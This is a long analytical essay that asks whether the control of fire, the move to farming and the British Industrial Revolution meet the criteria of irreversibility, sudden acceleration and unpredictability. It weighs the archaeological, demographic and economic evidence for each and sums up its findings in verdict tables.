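Whether fire brought a sudden acceleration depends partly on when people came to rely on it. The anthropologist Richard Wrangham puts this early. His cooking hypothesis, which he defends in *Control of Fire in the Paleolithic* (2017), ties fire to *Homo erectus*, a human species that appeared nearly two million years ago. The argument runs roughly as follows:

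1. Modern humans cannot survive on raw wild food, so their ancestors must at some point have come to depend on cooking.
2. Cooking softens food and releases more energy from it, so a species that cooks can manage with smaller teeth, weaker jaws and a shorter gut.
3. Early *Homo* already had small teeth and weak jaws, which would have made a raw diet hard to live on.
4. Later changes in anatomy, around 400,000 years ago, look too small to mark the start of cooking.
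5. So cooking probably began with early *Homo*, even though few traces of fire survive from that time.

The third step is open to challenge. *A bioenergetic approach* points out that cutting food up with stone tools also reduces chewing, and that *Homo erectus* may have eaten a lot of soft fat. In this account, early humans first kept fires to preserve meat and protect it from other animals, and cooked on them because they were already burning.

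*Human Brain Expansion during Evolution Is Independent of Fire Control and Cooking* raises a problem of timing, since the earliest evidence of fire it accepts is about 1 million years old, and brains had begun to grow long before then. The lower layer at Wonderwerk may narrow that gap considerably, but evidence of fire in a cave does not show that anyone cooked there.

Many archaeologists prefer a much later date. In *On the earliest evidence for habitual use of fire in Europe*, Roebroeks and Villa (2011) reviewed European sites and concluded that hominins moved north without using fire habitually, contrary to the common view that people needed it to settle places with freezing winters. They concluded that fire became important only from about 300,000 to 400,000 years ago. Roebroeks gave the University of Colorado the example of Happisburgh, a chilly site in England where people lived about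 800,000 years ago, apparently without fire.

MacDonald, Scherjon and colleagues (2021) report in *Middle Pleistocene fire use* that traces of fire become much more visible from around 400,000 years ago across large parts of the Old World, not just in Europe. They interpret this as the earliest sign of a cultural practice spreading widely between human groups.

However, missing traces are only weak evidence that fire was absent. Stepka, Azuri and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden signatures of early fire at Evron Quarry (1.0 to 0.8 Mya)*, used spectroscopy to detect fire at a site in Israel with no visible sign of it. Other early sites may also have undetected traces. McPherron, Turq and colleagues, in *Fire in Neandertal Adaptations in Western Europe*, also object that Roebroeks and Villa did not calculate what proportion of sites, or of layers within a site, contain evidence of fire.

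The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Hawks notes in *Did humans colonize the northern latitudes without fire?* that Roebroeks and Villa don't deny that some early humans used fire, only that they used it habitually. But Wrangham's cooking hypothesis requires habitual use, because occasional fires would not have changed human teeth. The evidence from Wonderwerk supports early use but doesn't show that people cooked regularly, so the hypothesis still rests mainly on anatomy.

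### How sudden was it?

If people first used fire about 1 million years ago and came to rely on it about 400,000 years ago, the change took 600,000 years, or some 24,000 generations. It counts as sudden acceleration on the looser reading only if the population had previously been taking longer than that to double. The population would have had to grow by less than about 0.00012% a year, or roughly one extra person a year in a population of 870,000. Growth among early foragers was certainly very slow, but nobody has population figures from that period that could show whether it was this slow.

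A late date makes the change look faster. If habitual use began and spread between 400,000 and 300,000 years ago, the change took at most 100,000 years, which would count as sudden if the population's doubling time was longer than that. But a habit can spread without making the population grow faster, and archaeological traces of fire are evidence only of the habit. Wrangham's early date doesn't show a sudden acceleration either, because it is based on changes in teeth and guts, which take many generations.

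The dates are too imprecise to test the stricter reading, an acceleration within one human lifetime. The sediments that date the Barnham site span about 12,000 years, and the lower layer at Wonderwerk could fall anywhere within a span of 720,000 years. If a band had learned to make fire in an afternoon and doubled its numbers within fifty years, archaeologists could not tell this apart from slow change.

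New finds also change the record. Before the Barnham excavation, the earliest evidence of fire-making came from Neanderthal sites in France about 50,000 years old. Barnham moved the date back by about 350,000 years, according to the Associated Press' *Humans were making fire 350,000 years earlier than previously thought, study finds* (2025). Anyone who had taken the 50,000-year date as the start of a sudden change would have been badly wrong.

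*Burn Selection*, a 2026 paper on burns in human evolution, plots fire-related innovations on a logarithmic timeline and describes their pace as accelerating. There are more of them in recent millennia, but recent technologies are also easier to find and date. Moreover, a speed-up long after people learned to control fire would not make the learning itself sudden.

### Groups that lost fire

The best evidence that people could go back to living without fire comes from two caves in southwest France, Pech de l'Azé IV and Roc de Marsal. Contrary to what one would expect, Neanderthals there used fire often in temperate periods and much less, or perhaps not at all, in cold ones. Sandgathe and his colleagues suggest that these Neanderthals could not make fire and relied on wildfires, which lightning starts less often in cold, dry climates. They later compared seven Neanderthal-era sites across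 Europe and at each found a larger share of burnt stone tools in the layers from warmer periods.

One objection is that wildfires would have become rarer in cold periods without disappearing, so people would still have come across fire often enough to remember how to use it. *Use it or lose it* (Arinyo i Prats, Sandgathe and colleagues, 2025) tests this with a model. A group starts with N experts who can collect an ember and turn it into a campfire. Whenever the group uses a wildfire, the number of experts returns to N. Between wildfires it shrinks exponentially, so that after t years it is N × e^(−t/τ), where τ is the time it takes to fall to about a third of its starting value. When the number drops below one, the group loses the skill for good.

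The longest gap the group can survive is therefore τ × ln N, or about 15 years with 43 experts and a τ of four years. Doubling the number of experts adds less than three years, which is why group size mattered least in the model. Irregular gaps mattered most. If wildfires come every five years on average, a group lives through about 200 gaps in a thousand years, and one gap longer than 15 years is enough to end the skill.

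Arinyo i Prats and colleagues found that the group lost the skill within a thousand years for most combinations of values they tried. They conclude that loss was more likely than retention, but this gives every combination equal weight, and nobody knows which combinations were common. The model also assumes that a group whose fire goes out cannot get embers from its neighbours. The model answers the objection by showing that such a loss is possible, but it can't show that one happened.

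Marks on stone tools suggest a different answer. Sorensen, Claud and Soressi (2018), in *Neandertal fire-making technology inferred from microwear analysis*, struck pyrite against replica handaxes and compared the damage with that on Neanderthal tools from France about 50,000 years old. They found probable or possible matches on 20 of the Neanderthal tools, including C-shaped impact marks and bundles of parallel scratches. Other minerals generally left different patterns. They found no pyrite residue, though they would hardly expect any to survive that long.

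Sorensen and colleagues add that being able to make fire could reduce the traces it leaves. People who can light a fire at will don't need to keep one burning for weeks, and where wood is scarce they have good reason to let it go out. Sparse traces in cold layers might therefore mean better technology rather than worse. But Sorensen and colleagues had not yet found marks of fire-making on tools from the colder periods in question. That Neanderthals made fire 50,000 years ago is also weak evidence that other groups could do so thousands of years earlier.

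More recent peoples provide firmer evidence. A survey of written accounts of 93 hunter-gatherer groups, summarized by Arinyo i Prats and colleagues, found that several groups could not make fire when observers described them. The Onges and the Yuquí collected natural fire, kept it going as long as they could, and borrowed from a neighbour if it went out. The Sirionó remembered that they had once made fire by friction. If all their fires died, they raided nearby settlements for more.

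Writers have often made the same claim about Aboriginal Tasmanians, but it is disputed. Early visitors saw them carrying fire, but people who carry fire may also know how to light it. The survey counted a skill as missing only when a report expressly said so, and that rule is sensible for the Tasmanians too. Even if the claim were true, it would apply only to making fire, since the Tasmanians did use it.

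The use of fire appears harder to reverse than the ability to make it. Groups have lost that ability and survived, but none of those in the survey stopped using fire. According to *Burn Selection*, every preindustrial culture of modern humans could at least maintain a fire.

### Bodies that need cooked food

If Wrangham is right that modern humans cannot live on raw wild food, giving up fire would now cause mass death. *Genetic Evidence of Human Adaptation to a Cooked Diet* cites indirect support from our genes. One gene for a protein in chewing muscles and two for tasting bitterness stopped working after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees but before they split from those of Neanderthals. These losses are consistent with a change to softer, less bitter food. But the interval covers several million years, and chopping meat might explain the loss of the muscle gene as well as cooking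 does.

An early dependence on cooking is hard to reconcile with the sites that lack traces of fire. If the common ancestors of Neanderthals and modern humans already needed cooked food, Neanderthals in France could not have gone without fire through long cold periods. Either they had fire that left few traces, as Sorensen and colleagues suggest, or they could still live on raw food. Similarly, if *Homo erectus* had to cook, its descendants at Happisburgh in England must have cooked too.

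People may well have kept fires long before they depended on them. A hominin at Wonderwerk could probably have let the fire die and eaten as its parents had.

### Unpredictability without forecasts

Fire probably meets the looser reading of unpredictability, even though no forecasts were recorded. Someone who carried a burning branch into a cave could foresee warmth and light that evening, but not that distant descendants would have smaller guts or use heat to make glue for their spears. However, this does little to distinguish fire from other developments, because nobody can foresee the effects of anything over thousands of generations.

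The stricter reading depends on whether earlier people could have understood an explanation. Fabius Maximus quotes the economist Brad DeLong on a twelve-year-old who refused to finish a letter describing her day to ancestors from before farming. She said this was impossible because the singularity "is not in our future but in our past". DeLong agreed that iPods and minivans would be hard to explain, but thought the ancestors would understand friendship and strict parents.

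Those ancestors were modern humans, who had fire and language. Hominins before fire had smaller brains, and nobody knows how much language they had, if any. They could surely have understood a campfire by sitting beside one. Marin-Monfort and colleagues note that even living primates use burnt ground, where predators are easier to see. But years of teaching probably could not have brought these hominins to understand life in a later human society.

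The degree of doubt depends on when people began to control fire. If they began in the time of early *Homo erectus*, the people before them had minds very different from ours. Davis and colleagues think cooking may then have helped brains to grow, in which case fire itself helped to create the difference. If control of fire began around 400,000 years ago, the people before that already had brains approaching the modern size, and they might have learned a good deal.

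### Verdict

| Criterion | Looser reading | Stricter reading |
|---|---|---|
| Irreversibility | Met: some groups lost fire-making, and some Neanderthals may have gone without fire, but humanity as a whole kept it | Met today for using fire, if people cannot live on raw wild food, though the date when this began is unknown; not met for making fire, since groups have survived without it |
| Sudden acceleration | Not shown: it would require an earlier doubling time of more than 100,000 to 600,000 years, and evidence that growth then sped up | Not shown, and the dates are too coarse to test it |
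| Unpredictability | Met, but almost any change this old would pass | Probably met if fire began with *Homo erectus*; doubtful if the change came about 400,000 years ago |

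## The move to farming

Farming has left much better evidence than fire. Archaeologists can date single charred grains, count skeletons in cemeteries, and compare regions where people farmed with regions where they kept hunting and gathering. They can therefore use numbers to test whether growth sped up, though they disagree about the answer.

The move to farming combined cultivation, in which people sow, tend and harvest plants, with domestication, an evolutionary change in the plants. Spengler, Tang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Seeking consensus on the domestication concept* that people can cultivate a plant without it ever evolving the traits of a crop.

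### How a wild grass became a crop

Wild wheat and barley scatter their own seed. When an ear ripens it shatters, and the grain falls to the ground. Mutations in two genes, BTR1 and BTR2, can stop this from happening. In the wild such a mutant does badly, because its seed stays on the stalk, but cultivation turns the defect into an advantage:

1. People harvest when the grain is ripe, by which time many normal ears have already dropped some of it.
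2. They cut the stalks, so the ears that held together contribute more than their share to the store.
3. They sow next year's field from that store, so it contains more mutants than this year's.
4. After enough harvests, nearly every plant keeps its grain until somebody threshes it.

Non-shattering can arise without anyone intending it. Larson, Piperno and colleagues (2014), in *Current perspectives and the future of domestication studies*, treat it as a by-product of harvesting with sickles or knives. Archaeologists can count the marks it leaves, because a wild ear breaks with a smooth scar, while threshing tears a domestic one and leaves a rough scar.

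The change took about 2,000 to 4,000 years for wheat, barley and rice, according to Larson and colleagues, who include two leading proponents of slow domestication, Dorian Fuller and Michael Purugganan. Some researchers once thought that strong selection could complete it in 100 to 200 years. For many centuries, people in the Near East stored large amounts of cereals that still looked wild, mixed with the weeds of cultivated fields. Crop traits changed at about the same rate as the traits of wild species under natural selection.

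Whitlam, Flohr and colleagues (2026), in *Developmental plasticity under human management shaped cereal evolution prior to domestication*, studied cereal domestication at two sites 25 kilometres apart in southern Jordan. At both, barley and emmer wheat still had wild-type scars in the period 9700–8700 BCE. At el-Hemmeh, the site that people also occupied around 7500–7000 BCE, both cereals were domestic by then. Barley grains there averaged 2.40 millimetres across in the early period and 2.47 in the later one, so they had nearly reached their later size while the plants were still wild.

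Archaeologists had often taken large grains as a sign of tilled fields. Whitlam and colleagues measured carbon isotopes, which reflect how much water a plant had while its grain was forming, and found that larger grains tended to come from wetter ground. Water explained only about a quarter of the variation at el-Hemmeh, and barley grains at the other site had more water but were smaller, so something else also affected their size. The weed evidence did not support the idea that tillage had enlarged the grain. Early cultivation was apparently a different activity from later farming, which makes it hard to date the start of farming.

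The slow account has critics. *When half is more than the whole* warns against reading the proportion of non-shattering remains too simply. Non-shattering also occurs in wild populations, and about 10% of scars in modern wild barley are rough. Abbo and Gopher dispute the claim that domestication was protracted, while Fuller, Denham and colleagues defend it in *Progress in domestication research*. Spengler and colleagues think opinion has moved towards slow, unconscious domestication but see no consensus yet.

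The slow pace is best documented for a few cereals. Larson and colleagues suggest that squashes and root crops may have changed faster, because people harvested them one at a time and could choose which to replant. For sorghum and pearl millet in Africa, *On the Origins and Dissemination of Domesticated Sorghum and Pearl Millet* reports that nobody has found a sequence of remains that would show how fast they changed.

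The archaeological sequences available outside the Near East look similar. In China's Lower Yangtze valley, non-shattering rice was dominant by about 7,000 years ago. *Rice Domestication Revealed by Reduced Shattering of Archaeological rice* describes the process as much like that of wheat and barley. Larson and colleagues count at least 11 regions where people domesticated plants or animals independently. Most of these domestications began either roughly 12,000 to 9,000 years ago or 7,000 to 4,000 years ago.

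### More births, according to the cemeteries

Slow domestication does not rule out sudden acceleration, since population could have jumped once the crops were good enough. The French anthropologist Jean-Pierre Bocquet-Appel argued that it did, and called the jump the Neolithic demographic transition. (The Neolithic is the period of the first farmers; in Europe, the Mesolithic is the period of foragers before it.)

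His evidence comes from the ages of the dead. A population with many births has a high proportion of young people, so a high proportion of its dead are young too. Bocquet-Appel divided the number of deaths between the ages of 5 and 19 by the number of all deaths from age 5 upwards, an index that *A new method for estimating growth and fertility rates using age-at-death ratios* explains. The index leaves out children under 5 because cemeteries tend to under-represent them.

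In Europe, he found that the proportion of immature skeletons rose abruptly by 20 to 30% over 500 to 700 years, according to Mongabay's *New evidence shows abrupt worldwide increase in birth rate during Neolithic period* (2006). He and Stephan Naji then found the same pattern in 60 prehistoric American cemeteries. His later review, *When the world's population took off*, estimates that women had about two more children each. He attributed this increase to a change in mothers' energy budgets, because settled women moved about less and ate more starchy food.

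Downey, Bocaege and colleagues (2014), in *The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe*, repeated the analysis with 101 European cemeteries, counting years from the local arrival of farming. The median index rose from 0.16 among foragers to 0.27 among farmers, and the increase continued for about 720 years. The starting level is uncertain because they had few skeletons from the last foragers.

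More births do not necessarily mean faster population growth. The skeletons cannot show how much death rates rose, and Bocquet-Appel himself thought they rose a great deal. In his theory, as *Demography of the Early Neolithic Population in Central Balkans* summarizes it, the population first grew by 1 to 2% a year. Then new diseases, water contaminated by faeces, shorter breastfeeding and a poorer diet killed more people, especially infants, until deaths caught up with births and growth stopped.

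### Counting people with radiocarbon dates

Archaeologists use radiocarbon dates to estimate population growth. Living things take in radioactive carbon until they die, and it decays at a known rate, so the amount left in charcoal or bone gives its age. Archaeologists assume that more people leave more of this material. They collect thousands of dates from a region, turn each into a spread of probable calendar years, and add the spreads together. They also correct for the greater loss of older material. The height of the resulting curve represents the relative size of the population over time.

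Zahid, Robinson and Kelly (2016), in *Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record*, estimated population growth from 7,900 radiocarbon dates from Wyoming and Colorado. The foraging population there grew by an average of 0.041% a year between 13,000 and 6,000 years ago, doubling about every 1,700 years. European societies that were farming or taking up farming grew at the same long-run rate, as did Australia and, in estimates that do not use radiocarbon, the world as a whole. The archaeologist Bettinger (2016), in *Prehistoric hunter–gatherer population growth rates rival those of agriculturalists*, welcomed the result. Zahid, Robinson and Kelly concluded that the climate or human biology, rather than how people got their food, had set the long-run rate.

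They also showed that such slow growth is sensitive to small changes in fertility. With the death rates of modern hunter-gatherers, a growth rate of 0.04% a year requires 4.11 births per woman. At 4.15 births, the rate doubles. We can estimate the effect of two extra births from the growth rate, which is roughly ln(R₀)/T, where R₀ is the number of daughters per woman who live to replace her and T is the length of a generation. Going from 4.11 births to 6.11 multiplies R₀ by about 1.49. If a generation lasts 25 years, growth rises to about 1.6% a year, and the population becomes some 90,000 times larger in 700 years. Populations did not grow nearly that much, so death rates must have risen closely behind birth rates.

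The cemetery evidence and the radiocarbon dates are therefore compatible. Farmers could have had many more children than foragers without their population growing any faster over thousands of years.

### Weak points of the method

Converting radiocarbon dates to calendar years can create false peaks, because the amount of radioactive carbon in the air has varied. Zahid and colleagues tested for this by drawing 1,000 sets of simulated dates from a smooth growth curve and converting them in the same way. Some peaks in the real data, such as those about 9,500 and 12,700 years ago, fell where the simulations also varied a lot, so they may well be artefacts. Many of the other swings were too large for the conversion to explain.

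Excavators also date some sites, particularly conspicuous ceremonial ones, far more often than others. Downey and colleagues dealt with this by grouping dates into phases of at most 200 years and counting each phase once. Burning old wood causes a different error by making a camp look older than it was.

The most serious problem in comparing foragers and farmers is that their sites held different numbers of people. Downey and colleagues estimated from living societies and excavated settlements that a farming site represents two to eight times as many people as a foraging one. If a region switches to farming and each settlement becomes four times as large while the number of dates stays the same, the curve will be flat even though the population has quadrupled.

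Independent evidence supports some of the radiocarbon curves. Downey and colleagues found that their curve correlated significantly with the cemetery index. *Dendrochronological dates confirm a Late Prehistoric population decline in the American Southwest* uses tree-ring evidence to support the population decline that radiocarbon dates suggest among Pueblo farmers. These checks make it likely that large rises and falls in the curves are real, but they are less help in comparing growth rates across a change in the way people lived.

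### Did growth speed up?

Several regions show a burst of population growth soon after farming arrived. In Kyushu, Japan, *A Bayesian approach for fitting and comparing demographic growth models* finds that the growth rate changed considerably about 100 years after the earliest evidence of rice farming. Around the Baltic, growth rose about 6,000 years ago from 1.9% to 6.1% per 25-year generation (roughly 0.08% to 0.24% a year). But summers there warmed by 2 °C over the next few centuries, and *Climate induced human demographic and cultural change in northern Europe* attributes the growth to the climate.

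If the earlier population doubled every 1,700 years, these bursts began quickly enough to count as sudden on the looser reading. But foragers had bursts as well. Zahid and colleagues found that forager populations in Wyoming and Colorado could grow or decline, averaged over a century, at more than ten times the long-run rate. If a temporary boom is enough, these foragers also went through several sudden accelerations. The criterion is useful only if the faster growth lasts, and nobody has shown that the farmers' growth did.

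No one has shown whether farming sped up long-run population growth. The long-run comparison is between European farmers and American foragers, rather than one population before and after it took up farming. Within Europe, Downey and colleagues found slow growth at forager sites before farming and much faster growth at farming sites afterwards. But the count of farming sites starts near zero, so part of its rise comes from farmers moving in and foragers taking up farming. Long-run growth may also have been faster than the dates suggest if farming settlements were several times larger than forager ones.

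A rate of 0.04% cannot have held throughout human history either. At that rate, a population of one billion in 1800 implies only a handful of people about 50,000 years ago. Growth must have been slower at some earlier time, but it could have sped up before farming began. Some genetic studies place a worldwide expansion before farming, although Zahid and colleagues caution that attempts to calculate growth rates from DNA have given contradictory results. An earlier rise in growth would be a problem for anyone who, like Robin Hanson, treats farming as the start of a new growth mode.

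There is no evidence that growth accelerated within one lifetime, as the stricter reading requires. The delay of about a century in Kyushu is the time before growth changed, not the time the change took. Foragers whose valley filled with farmers may well have seen their world transformed in a generation, but that would be fast migration rather than fast growth.

### Booms, busts and the retreat from cereals

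Early farming populations often grew and then shrank. *Regional population collapse followed initial agriculture booms in mid-Holocene Europe* (Shennan, Downey and colleagues, 2013) analysed radiocarbon dates from Central and Northwest Europe between 8,000 and 4,000 years ago and found booms followed by busts, rather than the steady growth others had assumed. Ten of the 12 regions had substantial rises, falls or both, according to Science News' *Ancient farming populations went boom, then bust*. The timing did not match known climate changes, and one co-author suggested that farmers had partly exhausted their resources.

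Researchers dispute both the pattern and its cause. *Multicentennial cycles in continental demography synchronous with solar activity and climate stability* links the European cycles to the climate after all. *Tracing long-term demographic changes*, which estimates population from settlements, finds no steep fall after the early growth in Central Europe and southern Scandinavia. But in the central Mediterranean, *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* reports that the population peaked about 7,500 years ago and then declined for roughly a thousand years. Roe and Hinz (2024), in *Estimating the prevalance of post-agricultural population declines through the global radiocarbon record*, note that nobody yet knows whether busts are intrinsic to early farming.

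A bust does not show that the survivors stopped farming. The best case of people giving up crops is Britain. Stevens and Fuller (2012), in *Did Neolithic farming fail?*, argue that cereals reached the British Isles around 4000 BC but were mostly abandoned by 3300 BC. On their account, people then lived largely by herding for 1,800 years and returned to crops on a large scale only in the Middle Bronze Age, around 1500 BC.

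In *Did Late Neolithic farming fail or flourish?*, Bishop tested the claim against plant remains from Scotland and questions whether it holds for all of the British Isles. Even if it does, Britons would have given up only half of farming, since herders still live on domesticated animals.

Similar retreats happened elsewhere at about the same time. *Population discontinuity in the Paris Basin*, a 2026 paper, reports a collapse between two phases of settlement and signs in the pollen that forest grew back between 2900 and 2500 BC. Forest also returned in southern Sweden, Denmark and northern Germany. The paper interprets this regrowth as a result of people abandoning fields and pastures, and compares it to the regrowth after the Black Death.

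Retreats like these fit the view that people could take up farming in part and give it up again. The political scientist James Scott, the anthropologist David Graeber and the archaeologist David Wengrow all hold this view. They describe early cultivators as mixing a few crops with hunting, fishing and gathering, and changing the mixture when it suited them. This would help explain why people cultivated plants for thousands of years without domestic crops.

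Despite these setbacks, humanity as a whole did not give up farming. *Explaining population booms and busts in Mid-Holocene Europe* describes the booms and busts as fluctuations around a rising trend, and in Britain the crops eventually returned. The looser reading of irreversibility allows for such local exceptions.

### When going back became deadly

The argument that farmers could not return to foraging is based on population density. Rough estimates put foragers at less than one person per square mile and early farmers at 20 or more. If a district with 20 people per square mile had to live on wild food that supports one, 19 of every 20 would have to leave or starve. Leaving helps only while there is empty land nearby, and less remains as farming spreads.

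The crop also came to depend on the farmer, because a cereal that keeps its grain on the stalk cannot easily sow itself. Fuller, Denham and Allaby, in *Plant domestication and agricultural ecologies*, describe people and plants as having evolved together while human population density rose. This resembles the "contingent irreversibility" of mitochondria, since the people who began harvesting wild barley did not intend to become unable to live without it.

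Competition probably removed the choice sooner in some places. Downey and colleagues found that the number of forager sites in Europe fell sharply once farming arrived. This could be because farmers took the foragers' land or because the foragers took up farming themselves, since archaeologists would then classify their sites as Neolithic. The dates of the sites don't show which happened.

The British case shows how much the stricter reading depends on the date. Stevens and Fuller found that population declined as people gave up cereals, but this need not mean that going back was deadly. A slightly lower birth rate is enough to shrink a population by 0.1% a year, which halves it in about 700 years, so a radiocarbon curve can look like a collapse even if nobody starved. Early farmers in thinly settled country could probably have returned to herding or foraging over several generations without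 mass death, but the inhabitants of a crowded river valley could not, and neither could the world's present population.

In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) rank the farming and industrial revolutions above all other technological changes. They call a change practically irreversible if no motivated group could undo it with the will, knowledge and resources available at the time. Farming worldwide meets that definition today, but farming in Britain around 3300 BC seems not to have met it, at least for crops.

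### Was farming bound to happen?

The anthropologists Peter Richerson, Robert Boyd and Robert Bettinger argue that farming was impossible during the last ice age and close to inevitable afterwards. The present warm period, the Holocene, began about 12,000 years ago and brought higher temperatures, more of the carbon dioxide that plants need to grow, and a fairly stable climate. A group that depends on a harvest can survive an occasional bad year, but it can't easily adapt its crops to a climate that keeps changing.

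The timing of the independent starts supports them. Larson and colleagues put *Homo sapiens* at about 200,000 years old, and the Holocene covers only 6% of that. If 11 regions had each started farming at a random time in those 200,000 years, the chance that all 11 would fall within the Holocene is 0.06 to the power of 11, or less than one in 20 trillion. People evidently did not discover farming by chance at unrelated times. They also knew the plants long before they farmed them. *When half is more than the whole* reports that people at Ohalo II, in Israel, were already gathering wheat, barley and oats in quantity 23,000 years ago, in the middle of the ice age.

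The calculation shows that the starts of farming had something in common, but climate is only one possible common factor. By the Holocene, people were also much more numerous and had spread to nearly every habitable region. Piperno (2017), in *Assessing elements of an extended evolutionary synthesis for plant domestication*, stresses that the first domestications happened during profound environmental upheaval around the world, so the disruption may have mattered as well as the stability that followed.

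The claim that farming was inevitable once the climate improved is harder to defend than the claim that it was impossible before then. Many of the independent starts came between 7,000 and 4,000 years ago, thousands of years after the improvement. In Australia, people kept foraging until outsiders brought farming in recent centuries. The better climate seems to have made farming likely to start somewhere eventually, without making it inevitable for any particular people.

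An observer who knew all this 15,000 years ago might have predicted that people would start to farm within the next several thousand years, but nobody alive then had that knowledge. Spengler and colleagues write that, under models of unconscious domestication, domestication was "inconceivable" to all ancient peoples. That may be too strong for some crops, since a gardener who replants the least bitter squash does foresee a better squash. But foreseeing a better squash is still far from foreseeing states, writing and epidemics.

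Those consequences also look more regular in hindsight than they could have looked in advance. States arose separately in several farming regions, so someone who had watched the first few could have made a fair guess about the next. The first farmers had no earlier case to learn from, but foragers in Britain shortly before 4000 BC could have seen farming villages across the Channel. On the looser reading, farming was unpredictable where it began, but much less so where it spread from a neighbouring region.

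Under the stricter reading, the question is whether foragers could have understood the outcome if someone had explained it. Fabius Maximus reprints a joke by Pat Mathews, set about 9,000 years ago, in which a shaman foresees a time when everybody can eat all the meat, fat and sweet things they want, and people consider this a terrible problem. His chief replies that the shaman has eaten strange mushrooms and is seeing everything backwards. The chief understands the prophecy but finds the values in it absurd.

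Bocquet-Appel's *The agricultural demographic transition during and after the agriculture inventions* traces the rise in births as far as the North American Arctic, where mobile foragers were still settling down in the twentieth century. People who grew up as foragers have therefore lived in farming societies, with their states and writing. They were no better prepared for these societies than someone from 15,000 years ago would have been, yet they learned to understand them.

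### Verdict

| Criterion | Looser reading | Stricter reading |
|---|---|---|
| Irreversibility | Met: some regions gave up fields or cereals for centuries, but humanity as a whole kept farming | Met today and in densely settled regions much earlier; probably not met for the first farmers, who were few enough to go back |
| Sudden acceleration | Doubtful: births rose and populations boomed within a few centuries, but nobody has shown that long-run growth became faster, and foragers had booms too | Not shown |
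| Unpredictability | Met where farming began, though its arrival may have been predictable in principle; weaker where people could watch farming neighbours | Not met: foragers had the same kind of brain, and recent foragers have learned to understand farming societies |

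## The Industrial Revolution

The Industrial Revolution began in eighteenth-century Britain, where machines, factories and coal gradually replaced hand tools, animals and firewood. In the blog post *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone*, the statistician Cosma Shalizi (2010) argues that this revolution was the singularity and "was over by the close of 1918". He calls the idea a "semi-crank pet notion", but at least two economists have endorsed it.

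### Shalizi's checklist

Most of the post is a list of six things that people expect from a singularity. Shalizi ticks off every one.

He starts with exponential technological growth that is too unpredictable for even geniuses to extrapolate far ahead. This meets the unpredictability criterion, but it counts as sudden acceleration only if growth was slower before.

The next items are a disorienting transformation of human life, the end of age-old limits of space and time, and the fusion of humans with machines. They describe how much changed, which is not one of the three criteria.

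The fifth item is the creation of vast, inhuman systems that process information and control people, by which Shalizi means markets and bureaucracies. These systems take the role that superintelligence has in other definitions. They calculate constantly, but he concedes that they "are not even intelligent, as we experience intelligence". Vinge probably would not have accepted them as a substitute for superhuman minds.

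Finally, Shalizi lists the drive of these systems to expand and draw in more and more of the world. This comes closest to irreversibility. It works through competition rather than dependence, because a group that stays outside a spreading market or empire may not be left alone for long.

The checklist therefore leaves sudden acceleration open, and DeLong (2013) gives an argument for it in *As Cosma Shalizi Says, "The Singularity Is in Our Past"*. Before 1800, he writes, an economy worked much the same way at the end of a century as at the beginning, and a historian had to look across perhaps 500 years to see it change. Since about 1750, economic change has been fast enough to drive the history of a single century.

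DeLong is less sure that the change is over. He divides it into a first stage from 1750 to 1870, which opened possibilities, and a second from 1870 to 2010, which set the patterns that the world is likely to grow into. When he wrote, only 5% of people lived in countries with an average income above $40,000 a year. Yet when introducing a later repost, he dates the singularity from 1776 to 1914, close to Shalizi's dates.

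In *The Singularity Is Over*, the economist J. W. Mason would change only one term on the list, replacing "self-regulating market system" with "capital". He adds that innovation has been slower in the past half-century than in any other fifty-year period since the late eighteenth century, though he gives no figures. One of his readers objected that countries such as China were still industrialising quickly. Both may be right, since Mason is talking about the invention of new techniques and the reader about their spread.

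### Estimates of British growth

Economists usually measure the Industrial Revolution by output per head. *The Quest for the Industrial Revolution*, a lecture by the historian E. A. Wrigley (2003), traces the older picture of a sharp take-off to a 1962 book by Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole. They found that British output per head grew more than three times as fast after 1785 as its average for the rest of the century. They estimated that it rose by 87% between 1760 and 1831.

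Two economic historians undermined this picture in the 1980s. In *British Industrialization Before 1841* (1982), Harley built new indices of industrial production and found that industry had grown about a third more slowly than people had thought. Nicholas Crafts then revised the figures for the whole economy. His estimates, reported by Wrigley, show output per head rising by only 29% between 1760 and 1831.

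The revision raised estimates of the economy's size before the take-off. The figures for the mid-nineteenth century had changed little, so slower growth up to then meant that the economy must have been larger at the start. Crafts's rates imply that national output in 1760 was about 60% larger than Deane and Cole had supposed. By the standards of the time, Britain was already rich when its revolution was supposed to begin.

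Crafts later revisited the question using new evidence that more Britons worked in industry in the mid-eighteenth century than he had assumed. The industrial workforce must therefore have grown less afterwards than he had thought, and output per industrial worker must have grown faster. But he concludes that the picture of slow overall growth remains basically intact.

*English Economic Growth*, by Broadberry, Campbell and colleagues, extends the figures back to the Middle Ages and estimates that English income per head grew by 0.20% a year between 1270 and 1700. Growth came in bursts, the strongest during the Black Death crisis and after 1650. From 1700 to 1870 the British rate was still only 0.48%.

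People describe the earlier figures in very different ways. Broadberry, Campbell and colleagues (2015), in *British Economic Growth, 1270–1870*, stress that output per head doubled between 1270 and 1700, which contradicts the traditional view of medieval stagnation. *From stagnation to sustained growth* (2025), a Nobel Prize background paper that uses their data, calls growth over nearly the same period "almost indiscernible". Both descriptions are fair, because growth of 0.20% a year doubles an economy in about 350 years but is too slow for anyone living through it to notice.

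In *Six Centuries of British Economic Growth*, Crafts and Mills (2016) found no trend growth in output per person before the 1660s. They then found two significant accelerations, one before the Industrial Revolution and one after it.

### A decade, a lifetime and all of history

The table below lists several of these estimates, with the doubling time each rate implies. The figures for 1820 to 1870 come from the economist Angus Maddison, whose estimates Wrigley also gives.

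| Place and period | Estimate by | Growth in output per head, per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| England, 1270–1700 | Broadberry and colleagues | 0.20% | about 350 years |
| Britain, 1700–1760 | Crafts | 0.31% | about 220 years |
| Britain, 1760–1780 | Crafts | 0.01% | about 7,000 years |
| Britain, 1780–1801 | Crafts | 0.35% | about 200 years |
| Britain, 1801–1831 | Crafts | 0.52% | about 130 years |
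| United Kingdom, 1820–1870 | Maddison | 1.25% | about 55 years |

No single decade before 1800 stands out. According to Crafts's figures, output per head barely grew between 1760 and 1780, when the spinning jenny and James Watt's steam engine appeared.

A calculation by the economic historian Joel Mokyr, which Wrigley cites, shows how inventions could spread quickly while the economy as a whole grew slowly. Suppose a modern sector makes up 10% of the economy and grows by 4% a year, while the traditional 90% grows by 1%. The whole economy then grows by only 1.3%. The two sectors take 74 years to become equal in size, and even then overall growth is only 2.5%, so an abrupt jump was unlikely even with remarkable new machines.

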